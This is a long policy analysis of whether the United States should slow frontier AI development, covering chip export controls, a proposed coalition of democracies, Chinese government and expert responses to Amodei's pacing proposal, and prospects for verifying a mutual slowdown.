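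It also matters when a country uses its lead to slow down. The AI Futures Project favours a sharp slowdown once companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. An extra month would help more then, because safety researchers will have better AI tools and haste will be more dangerous. But a government that plans to wait may change its mind, or may still be debating whether the moment has come after it has passed. The group's members disagree about whether to slow down sharply now, though all of them would start practising.

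### A gift to China?

The obvious objection to slowing down is that China would benefit. The Trump administration wants American laboratories to outpace Chinese ones, and Trump has claimed that efforts to limit AI are part of a "conspiracy". Anthropic's institute warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors" catch up.

The AI Futures Project's main answer is that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. American officials would have to notice in time, which could be difficult because Chinese companies may have private models that are better than their public ones. Speeding up would also mean abandoning caution when the models were most dangerous. China might slow down too, since it also has reason to fear unsafe AI, but a plan for the United States to slow down alone cannot count on that.

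The risk of theft is a better argument for slowing down. American companies cannot yet keep out hackers working for a foreign state, so if the companies rushed to build superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterwards. Their lead in public models would then give them very little advantage. If they developed AI more slowly and used the time to strengthen their security, they might have a larger lead when it mattered most.

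*America First*, a newsletter post, takes the argument about copying further. It speculates that if Chinese companies progress mainly by copying American models, the United States could slow the whole world by slowing itself, without any treaty. The post proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. Its argument is awkward for Anthropic, because the more Chinese companies depend on distillation, the less an American slowdown would help them overtake. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro despite Anthropic's new defences, which is some evidence that Chinese companies don't depend on distillation completely.

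*America First* also suggests that American companies could release new capabilities more slowly while continuing to develop them internally at nearly full speed. This would protect the lead, because rivals would have less to copy. But it would do little to reduce the danger that worries Amodei, since recursive self-improvement happens inside the companies.

A waiting period has the opposite weakness. It restricts a developer's internal use of a new model but does not stop the developer from selling it. A Chinese laboratory could buy access, distil the model and use the copy in its own research before the American developer was allowed to use the original. Better defences against distillation would reduce this problem. Making customers wait too would also help, but the developer would lose some revenue.

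### Is a year or two enough?

Lifland raises the other main objection, that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI helped with the safety research. In the table above, the leading country would get as much as four years only if it were two years ahead and China slowed down by half.

The AI Futures Project gives an example of what a purely domestic slowdown might achieve. Development at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over, and careful regulation cuts this to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The numbers are illustrative, and many researchers would start from a much lower risk. But if a slowdown cut a 10% risk in the same proportion, more than 5% would remain. American aviation regulators, by comparison, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

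Mowshowitz doubts Amodei's strategy for a different reason. Amodei believes that a leading company can pull its competitors towards better safety practices, and that it has more influence when it is ahead. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff because Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, especially since a company in second place can also set an example.

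These critics would still take many of the same first steps. Lifland called the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thought it useful as practice. He and Amodei disagree about what happens if the lead runs out before the safety work is finished. Amodei has promised to stop if he concludes that nobody can build AI safely, but he has also written that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first. Without an agreement with China, he might be unable to stop and also keep those states from building it.

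## Do export controls and a coalition of democracies help or hinder an agreement?

Amodei wants the United States to seek an understanding with China on AI safety while keeping China short of chips. These aims support each other if the shortage gives Beijing a reason to bargain, but they conflict if it convinces Beijing that every proposed limit is another way to hold China back. His plan for a coalition of democracies has the same difficulty, because its members would try to contain some of the states whose cooperation an agreement requires.

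### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export office, requires a licence to sell AI chips above a set level of performance to China. Similar rules cover chipmaking machines and the fast memory that AI chips need. The bureau also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to buy controlled goods and rarely get one. The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so the US government can restrict which customers a factory in Taiwan supplies.

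Banning chip sales to China reduces the computing power it can add this year, while banning sales of chipmaking machines reduces what it can make for itself later. In *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, the former US intelligence officer Christian Chung argues that American strategy should above all keep China unable to make advanced chips in quantity. He wants tighter limits on an older kind of lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon. China is allowed to buy these machines to make ordinary chips, but some experts think they can also produce Huawei's AI chips.

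### Four years of tightening and loosening

The United States restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China as early as 2019 and of AI chips in 2022, and tightened the chip controls in each of the next three years, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the think tank CNAS. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the computing power that most countries could import. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

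In April 2025 the administration stopped direct sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to meet the American limits, and three months later it allowed them again, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Licences for the more powerful H200 followed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences that the bureau granted for Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, which the records mark "Approved, not shipped". Three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* said that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

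Few of these chips reached China, partly because Beijing did not want many. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The next month China let ByteDance and Tencent import some, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By 18 November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China, although Washington still allowed the sales (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

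Chinese companies had other ways to get computing power. SemiAnalysis calculates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). By comparison, an AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi would draw five gigawatts. Chinese companies also rented American chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts those rentals. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule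 by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several sites. Operators of data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off the customer.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. On 23 November the Commerce Department also put Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer, on the Entity List. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department had earlier paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the export office.

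Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, admitted to Congress in early December that some chips had ended up in China but said Nvidia had not known (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Days earlier, White House adviser Kevin Hassett had said that controls would tighten if the government confirmed such shipments (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

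### How controls could help an agreement

Controls can allow more time for safety work if they slow Chinese developers, and some of those developers say they do. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes a Tencent executive who in May 2025 called the shortage of chips and computing resources "the most severe problem". A year earlier, DeepSeek's founder had said that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips, never money. Executives have reasons to blame a shortage when they fall behind, but Moonshot's forecast of longer gaps between its models also suggests that the controls are slowing development. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that China's best AI chips were falling further behind America's, largely because of American and allied controls.

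Rhodium Group estimated that strict enforcement of the export controls, including an end to H200 licences, would raise American compute in 2027 from six times China's to twelve times. By 2030 the ratio could be anywhere from five to seventeen, depending on how well China scales up its own chip production. The controls are therefore a fairly safe way to gain a year or two, but relying on them for longer is risky.

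Controls also give the United States something to trade. In a recent deal, the Trump administration suspended for a year a measure extending the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies, and China suspended its controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. So Beijing will make concessions for relief from controls, though this one concerned minerals and did not limit AI. Chung objects to such trades because China can keep building its system of mineral controls during the suspension, while front companies use the American suspension to buy chips.

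The threat of further controls may matter as much as the existing ones. After the November rule, economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate "night and day" with friendly members of Trump's team, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). China can threaten controls too, since its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire that month.

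Export controls slow Chinese developers and give Washington something to trade in negotiations, but once Washington trades a control away, it no longer slows those developers. If Washington refuses to relax any controls, as Amodei advises, an agreement would offer Beijing only safety and perhaps a promise of no new restrictions. That may be enough if Beijing fears losing control of AI, but it would want more if it doubts the danger.

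Controls might also keep computing power where someone can monitor it. An American cloud company can measure how much computing power a customer uses and cut the customer off, but it can do neither once the chips are in a Chinese data centre. Chung would therefore rent computing power to Chinese customers instead of selling them chips. But SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond to the November rule by training their models in China and running the finished ones abroad. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit training. The rule may therefore move training, the work inspectors most need to see, to China, where some of it may run on smuggled chips that nobody would want to declare.

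The export office could avoid this by licensing rentals to Chinese companies that accept monitoring. In a similar scenario from Rhodium Group, American cloud companies handle all Chinese remote access, and the American advantage in compute falls from seven times in 2027 to between three and five times in 2030. The United States would give up part of its advantage in return for knowing more about what Chinese developers do.

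### Do controls harden Beijing?

The Chinese foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and critics of controls think such anger has practical effects. Nvidia's Huang argues that restrictions help Huawei build a protected market at home, while licensed sales preserve American influence (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). If China stops needing American chips, Washington can no longer withhold them to slow Chinese developers or offer them in negotiations.

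The history of the H200 is evidence against Huang's argument. When Washington offered the chips, Beijing rationed them, which suggests that it wants to replace American suppliers even when they are willing to sell. China also set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips. But the controls may still have sped up the existing policy. Beijing's refusal of H200s in 2026 could itself be a result of the restrictions that began in 2022, because a government that has lost a supplier once has good reason to distrust the next offer.

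The record of 2026 does not show talks on AI going better when Washington loosened export controls, as they should if controls were the main obstacle. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in May, after months in which Washington had approved H200 sales, but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new rule took effect. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported agreement on basic safety measures, whereas EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on advanced technology.

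Tighter controls did not end the talks. But three meetings are a small sample, and neither a communication channel nor undefined guardrails would require China to give up any AI development. Resentment of the controls would matter more if Washington asked for a limit that did require this.

Export controls could help secure an agreement by making it worse for China to go without one. Suppose having no deal is worth 40 points to Beijing if it can buy chips freely and 25 if it cannot, while a deal that kept China permanently behind is worth 30. China would refuse that deal without controls and accept it with them, which is the case for negotiating from strength. But if Beijing expects its own chips to raise the value of having no deal from 25 to 35 within a few years, it will wait. It will also refuse if the controls make the Americans so confident that they offer a deal worth only 20.

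The United States could improve its offer by relaxing export controls in return for inspections. If access to chips raised the value of the deal to 38, China would do better to sign than to wait for its own factories. The United States would then have to accept a stronger Chinese AI industry and rely on inspections to learn what that industry was doing.

### Two nuclear precedents

Western pressure preceded the treaty that removed intermediate-range nuclear missiles from Europe. In December 1979, after the Soviet Union had deployed new missiles aimed at western Europe, NATO decided to deploy its own and also offered to negotiate limits on both. The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. It returned in 1985, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500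 to 5,500 kilometres and to allow inspections.

NATO had offered from the start to give up the weapons it was using as pressure. To follow this example, the American government would have to tell China what it must do to get the chip controls lifted. The comparison has other limits. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted to reduce military spending, so pressure alone cannot explain the treaty. The two sides also had roughly equal nuclear forces overall, whereas China is well behind in making chips. And chips, unlike missiles, have civilian uses, including running hospitals and businesses.

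Exclusion had a different effect on China's nuclear programme. The Soviet Union had promised to help China build a bomb, but in June 1959 it refused to hand over a sample weapon, citing its talks with the United States and Britain on banning nuclear tests. China continued alone and named its first bomb 596, after the year and month of the refusal. It denounced the 1963 test ban treaty as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly, tested its bomb in October 1964, and did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

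This case closely resembles a freeze on AI, since China was behind and rejected limits written by the countries ahead of it. But China had decided to build a bomb in 1955, so the Soviet refusal only strengthened an existing ambition. Catching up was also easier in one respect, because a few bombs can deter a much stronger enemy, while a country competing in AI needs millions of advanced chips and must replace them every few years.

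The Cold War also shows that export controls and arms control can coexist. From about 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which Chung credits with slowing Soviet access. The superpowers signed several nuclear treaties during that time. However, CoCom did not stop the Soviet Union from matching the United States in the weapons those treaties limited, whereas controls on AI chips are meant to keep China from catching up in the technology an agreement would cover.

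### Who could join the coalition?

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that democracies build AI together according to their shared values, with each keeping its sovereignty. Members would freely share chips and chipmaking machines and deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety standards for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, to spare companies conflicting rules. Their police and intelligence agencies would work together against misuse. Members would also defend one another against hostile AI, with enough AI-run cyberdefences, drones and classified computing power for the whole group.

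Democracies would join the coalition first, and every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards against it. Amodei hopes the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of staying outside would then persuade other governments to meet these standards, ideally until the whole world belonged.

The Chinese government could not meet the condition on repression without changing how it rules. The commitment to mutual defence would also require China to join an alliance formed largely to defend against it. The coalition could therefore strengthen the democracies' position in talks with Beijing, but those talks would have to take place outside it. Amodei treats negotiation with China as a separate step.

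Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, objects that the risks cross the coalition's borders, since a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. He argues that a closed group lacks the verification and legitimacy needed to manage such risks, because verification requires access to the places where the danger is, and legitimacy requires that those who must obey the rules helped to write them. He points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, were designed to include rivals as well as allies.

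Ryan would open a United Nations process on verifying frontier AI and have a body with wider membership than any coalition certify the most dangerous systems. But wide membership does not guarantee verification. Most countries had joined the convention banning biological weapons by 2001, when negotiations to add inspections collapsed after the United States rejected the draft. Ryan takes this as a reason to start designing inspections early. It also suggests that a UN process could take a decade and still fail, while Amodei wants to slow AI development now.

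Supporters of the coalition can reply that such groups can add members over time. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict exports that could help make bombs, began in 1975 with seven countries, including the Soviet Union, and now has 48, including China, which joined in 2004. But that group grew around an agreement between the main rivals of its time, whereas Amodei's coalition would begin by excluding one of today's main rivals.

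Different dangers can also require agreements among different countries. The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute, so they could limit most frontier training before a coalition or the United Nations had agreed on rules. Preventing terrorists anywhere from misusing open-weight models would require many more countries to take part. A coalition of democracies is most useful for setting common testing standards and enforcing chip controls, which do not require China's consent.

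### The countries in between

Ryan notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, though many have weak cyber defences and hospitals that an epidemic could overwhelm. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes how governments in Southeast Asia already have to decide whether to build on American or Chinese technology and how to stop companies from diverting restricted chips.

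Singapore responded to the November rule by calling itself "a trusted international business hub" and saying that it did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The rule could end the region's data-centre boom (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) feared damage to the region's reputation, though the report also identified a chance to strengthen local oversight.

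These governments also have to judge whether American policy will last. A country that turns away Chinese customers loses their business at once, and Washington may then let Nvidia sell to them, as it did with the H20. Chung warns that this uncertainty weakens allies' reasons to cooperate. CNAS reported in 2025 that even close partners were growing sceptical of American economic pressure and that some wanted computing power from non-American suppliers.

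The current controls do not follow the line between democracies and autocracies. The November rule imposes new licence requirements on Brazil and Indonesia, which elect their governments, while in 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy, import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Chung wants Singapore and Malaysia to join a new version of CoCom that would share intelligence on smuggling, but the United States has just put both on a list of countries from which it expects chips to be diverted.

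## How do China's government and experts see the debate?

China's government has neither agreed nor refused to slow AI development. It distrusts American calls for a slowdown, mainly because the people making them also want to keep advanced chips out of China. It proposes a different kind of cooperation that would spread AI to poorer countries. Chinese experts disagree about how seriously to take the danger that motivates the American calls.

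### Two replies to Amodei

Amodei published his call for pacing on Saturday 12 September 2026, and the foreign ministry answered on Monday. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He did not discuss whether development should slow down. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes the commerce ministry, which took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan noted that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. Trump had played down the idea of a slowdown the day before.

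Both ministries were objecting to an essay that warned a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world and called for continued restrictions on chip sales. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

On 8 December a Bloomberg reporter asked the ministry a narrower question, whether China would agree to the kind of coordinated slowdown Amodei had described. Amodei opposed a pause by American companies alone, but thought everyone should act if a pause were global and verifiable and included China. Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026) shows that spokesperson Mao Ning did not say yes or no. She said that regulation had to strike the right balance and that measures to prevent loss of control needed timely improvement. She also said China supported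 in-depth talks on AI safety at the United Nations and in other multilateral forums, to reach a framework with broad consensus. Zhang (2026), in *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？*, reported her answer for the Global Times without criticizing Amodei.

Mao's answer was milder than Guo's, and it mentioned loss of control. The change in tone is weak evidence of a change in policy, though, because Guo was responding to an essay in favour of US restrictions on China, while Mao was responding to a question about a joint pause. The day after her answer, following reports that the CIA was helping American AI companies stay ahead of China, Mao criticised attempts to seek "absolute advantage and technological monopoly". She added that China would safeguard its right to development, according to Xinhua's *Relevant parties should join hands to ensure AI development* (2026).

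The United Nations framework she prefers would need broad consensus among 193 states, so it would take much longer to negotiate than a deal between the United States and China, and China could keep building AI in the meantime.

### Is safety talk a cover for containment?

Qi (2026), in the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, presented the two sides of the American debate as different ways to preserve American dominance. House Speaker Mike Johnson had just rejected a moratorium on the grounds that the United States would lose its edge over China. Amodei wanted to slow down but also to tighten chip controls. Qi described both positions as containment, the name of the American Cold War policy of stopping the spread of Soviet power. Chinese state media use the word for American efforts to hold back China's technology.

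The experts Qi quoted doubted that any slowdown would happen. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said of American companies that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the warnings about runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead.

Johnson and Amodei both want the United States to stay ahead, but that does not make the safety warnings insincere, because a slowdown is a poor way to contain China. The American government can deny chips to Chinese companies without slowing any American one, and a slowdown at home shrinks the lead that containment is meant to protect. Ma's prediction has also partly failed, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both since delayed some of their own work, though these are small steps.

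The charge fits two other American proposals even less well, because neither would preserve American dominance. Scher and colleagues would let Chinese inspectors veto large American training runs, and the AI Futures Project would publish American research methods for everyone to use. Qi's article doesn't discuss either proposal.

Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator whom Stan quotes, raised a narrower objection that is harder to answer. He pointed out that Amodei accepts that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation but is openly trying to widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, told the Associated Press that Beijing has an obvious question: if Washington wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

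If both countries slowed down equally while the chip controls stayed in place, China would remain behind and have fewer means of catching up later. Beijing could reject those terms even if it believed everything Amodei says about the danger, so one could infer little from a refusal about how much it fears AI.

### What China proposes

Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and China followed it with an action plan at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to create it on 16 July 2026. According to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), the founders included 12 countries in Asia and 10 in Africa, as well as Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia. Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*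 (2026) reported that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

The 2026 conference opened the day after the signing. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), and Xi gave the opening speech in person for the first time. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked countries to encourage open-source AI, align their technical standards and help poorer countries build their own capacity. He said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase that covers American chip controls without naming them.

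Xi made three specific promises. China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years. It would set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It would also enable 30 countries to use a Chinese AI system that warns of dangerous weather. The training is modest, at about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world.

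Poorer countries have their own reasons to welcome these offers. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that in consultations before a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, governments ranked building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Wang and Jiang, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, describe the main imbalance in AI as the concentration of computing power, data, models and standard-setting in a few countries and leading companies. Governments without their own data centres may find that description more relevant than warnings about superintelligence.

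Some countries are working with both sides. In June 2026, Kazakhstan, a founding member of WAICO, also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that tries to secure the supply of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure.

### What would these proposals require of China?

WAICO will be an independent organisation outside the UN system that promotes cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI, according to the summary in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Neither description includes a limit on training, a duty to report dangerous models or a right to inspect data centres. Even if WAICO adopted such rules, they would not bind the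 United States unless it joined.

China also issued a Chair's Statement at the end of the Shanghai conference, which a host can do without asking other governments to sign. Several of the 15 points in Jiemian's text of the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) concern frontier AI. One warns that more advanced models could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It also says that leading companies "should advance R&D with prudence", equip their models with guardrails and guard against systemic risks. Another calls for global crisis management and emergency response.

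These points resemble what Western advocates of safety rules ask for, but "should" creates no obligation. The statement specifies no test that a model must pass, no threshold at which a developer must stop, and no authority to check, so a company could claim to be prudent whatever it did. Xi's offers of training and technology would cost China some money but would not slow its laboratories.

The statement also encourages companies to share open-source models "in a responsible manner" while respecting each company's choice, so a developer can publish its best model or keep it private. Open models help countries that cannot afford American ones, and they spread Chinese technology. But nobody can recall a published model, which makes openness hard to reconcile with a promise of permanent human control.

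### Human control in speeches and in law

In his Shanghai speech, Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". This is the clearest sign that concern about losing control of AI has reached the top of the Chinese government. He did not say which systems worried him or how anyone would check that people still controlled them.

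Official Chinese statements on AI safety can be hard to interpret because the word *anquan* means both safety and security. When officials want AI to be *anquan*, they may mean that it should obey its developers, resist hackers or avoid politically forbidden content. In December, Mao used a more specific word, *shikong*, which means loss of control, though it can also describe a situation that has got out of hand.

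Chinese law deals mainly with AI that the public can use. Interim measures that took effect in August 2023 require companies to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities if their generative AI services could influence public opinion. The services' output must uphold "core socialist values". Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. These binding rules let the state keep a chatbot off the market.

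But the 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They therefore wouldn't cover a company that used a new model internally to build the next one, which is how recursive self-improvement would happen. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and its partners updated in September 2025, does discuss loss of control, but it is guidance and carries no penalties.

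Chinese officials describe the system as unfinished. Xi said in July that China was "continuously improving" its laws and policies on AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, later called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, the Associated Press reported.

The US government requires less of its developers. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme under which companies give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. China's measures are stricter about what a public chatbot may say, but neither those measures nor the US order would require a developer to stop using a model that had become hard to control.

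### Chinese experts on loss of control

Several of China's best-known computer scientists have treated loss of control as a serious danger for years. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in May 2024, warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, wrote it with Hinton, Bengio and others. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who has advised the government on AI, were also co-authors.

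In March 2024 Yao, Zhang, Xue and other Chinese experts met Western scientists in Beijing and agreed on a list of red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. That would rule out the fully automated self-improvement that Amodei wants to prohibit. The scientists signed as individuals, so their list did not commit any government or company.

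Xiao Qian, vice-dean of the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua, takes a position closer to the government's. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), an essay Xiao wrote for China Daily, lists loss of control among the risks of frontier AI, along with cyberattacks, biological misuse and military instability. Xiao calls for the United States and China to discuss safety standards, risk evaluation and crisis communication even while they compete. The essay contrasts treating AI as a strategic asset with treating it as a public good to share, and attributes the second approach to China. That account omits the Chinese military's purchases of AI.

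A month later, the Global Times report on Amodei's essay quoted Xiao pointing out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Xiao can believe without contradiction that frontier AI is dangerous and that Amodei has a commercial motive. Many Western critics of Anthropic believe both.

Other experts in the Global Times put the blame elsewhere. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute, said in Qi's article that Americans assume other countries will do to them what they would do to others. He believed this zero-sum thinking was splitting the global supply chain, and that no country could handle AI's challenges alone. Stan quotes the newspaper's report on Amodei's essay, in which Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said an AI firm becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe its technology as deciding national security and the future of civilisation. That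 makes ordinary commercial competition harder, whatever the firm intends.

Published opinion may not show the full range of Chinese views. Xiao's essay appeared in a state newspaper, and the Global Times chose experts who supported its argument. A Chinese scientist who wanted Beijing to accept Amodei's offer would have had little chance of appearing there in September. Academic collaborations leave more room to express concern about safety. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists contributors from Tsinghua and the Chinese companies ZTE and Sina Weibo alongside German academics. It warns of fragmented governance and argues for a common framework.

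### Sincere concern or strategy?

China's calls for cooperation have two common interpretations. One is that its leaders fear uncontrolled AI and want help preventing it. The other is that they want to slow the United States or win influence over other countries. Both can be true, since a government can fear a technology and still try to benefit from the rules for it.

The official statements of 2026 give little support to the idea that Beijing is trying to talk the United States into slowing down. If it were, it should have welcomed Amodei's September essay, or at least the essay's call for American companies to slow down, but it did not. Nor did it agree in principle to a verifiable pause in December, which would have required no immediate sacrifice and put pressure on Amodei to keep his word. The December answer is weaker evidence than the September one, however, because spokespeople rarely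 announce new policy in reply to a reporter.

The evidence that China wants influence is much stronger. It proposed WAICO, hosts its headquarters and presents it as a way to meet poorer countries' needs. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as reflecting an ambition to lead global standards and infrastructure. Officials who train on Chinese systems are more likely to buy them later. Beijing also has an interest in weakening the case for export controls, which would explain why Xi objected to stretching the concept of national security and why the Chair's Statement calls for stable AI supply chains.

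None of this shows that Chinese leaders are indifferent to the danger. Actions that required China to give something up would show how much they fear it. For example, the government could require companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to test new models before using them internally and to stop if a model failed. It could also accept foreign inspectors in its data centres, or prevent companies from publishing the weights of models that are good at hacking. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which can build working cyberattacks, in the same summer that the Chair's Statement warned of threats to critical infrastructure. Beijing may not have recognised the model's abilities in time, or it may value openness more than it fears this risk.

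If China accepted equal limits on training while the chip controls remained, that would be strong evidence of fear, because it would be giving up its best chance to catch up. Its concern would look shallow if it refused equal limits even when Washington offered to lift the controls. Another test is whether WAICO's members could adopt a safety rule for Chinese companies against Beijing's wishes.

American calls for safety deserve the same test, which Anthropic passes in part. It has accepted small disadvantages with its delayed training run and 14-day waiting period. But it would keep the controls on its Chinese competitors whatever China agreed to on safety, and Karpf argues that its proposed rules would also burden its American competitors. Its record would be stronger if it supported relaxing some controls in return for limits that Americans could check.

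The US government has done less than Anthropic. Trump has said he wants to keep the American lead, and his executive order asks companies only for voluntary cooperation. Pax Silica, like WAICO, gathers other countries around one power's technology. A Chinese official would find hardly any proof that Washington would slow its own companies, and an American official would find little proof that Beijing would do so.

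People outside government have gone much further. Scher and colleagues would give up the American lead for a joint halt, and the red lines that Yao and his colleagues signed would restrict Chinese laboratories as much as American ones. Experts in both countries have therefore supported limits on their own side, but none of them can commit a government.

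## Could rivals that distrust each other verify a slowdown?

Rivals can keep an agreement without trusting each other if each can detect cheating before the cheater benefits. In the earlier stag hunt, a country should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than about 52% likely to do the same. It could get that confidence from a friendly rival or from good inspections of a hostile one. If Washington could find a secret Chinese training run in time, its decision to slow down would depend much less on the character of the Chinese government, and the same is true for Beijing if it could find a secret American one.

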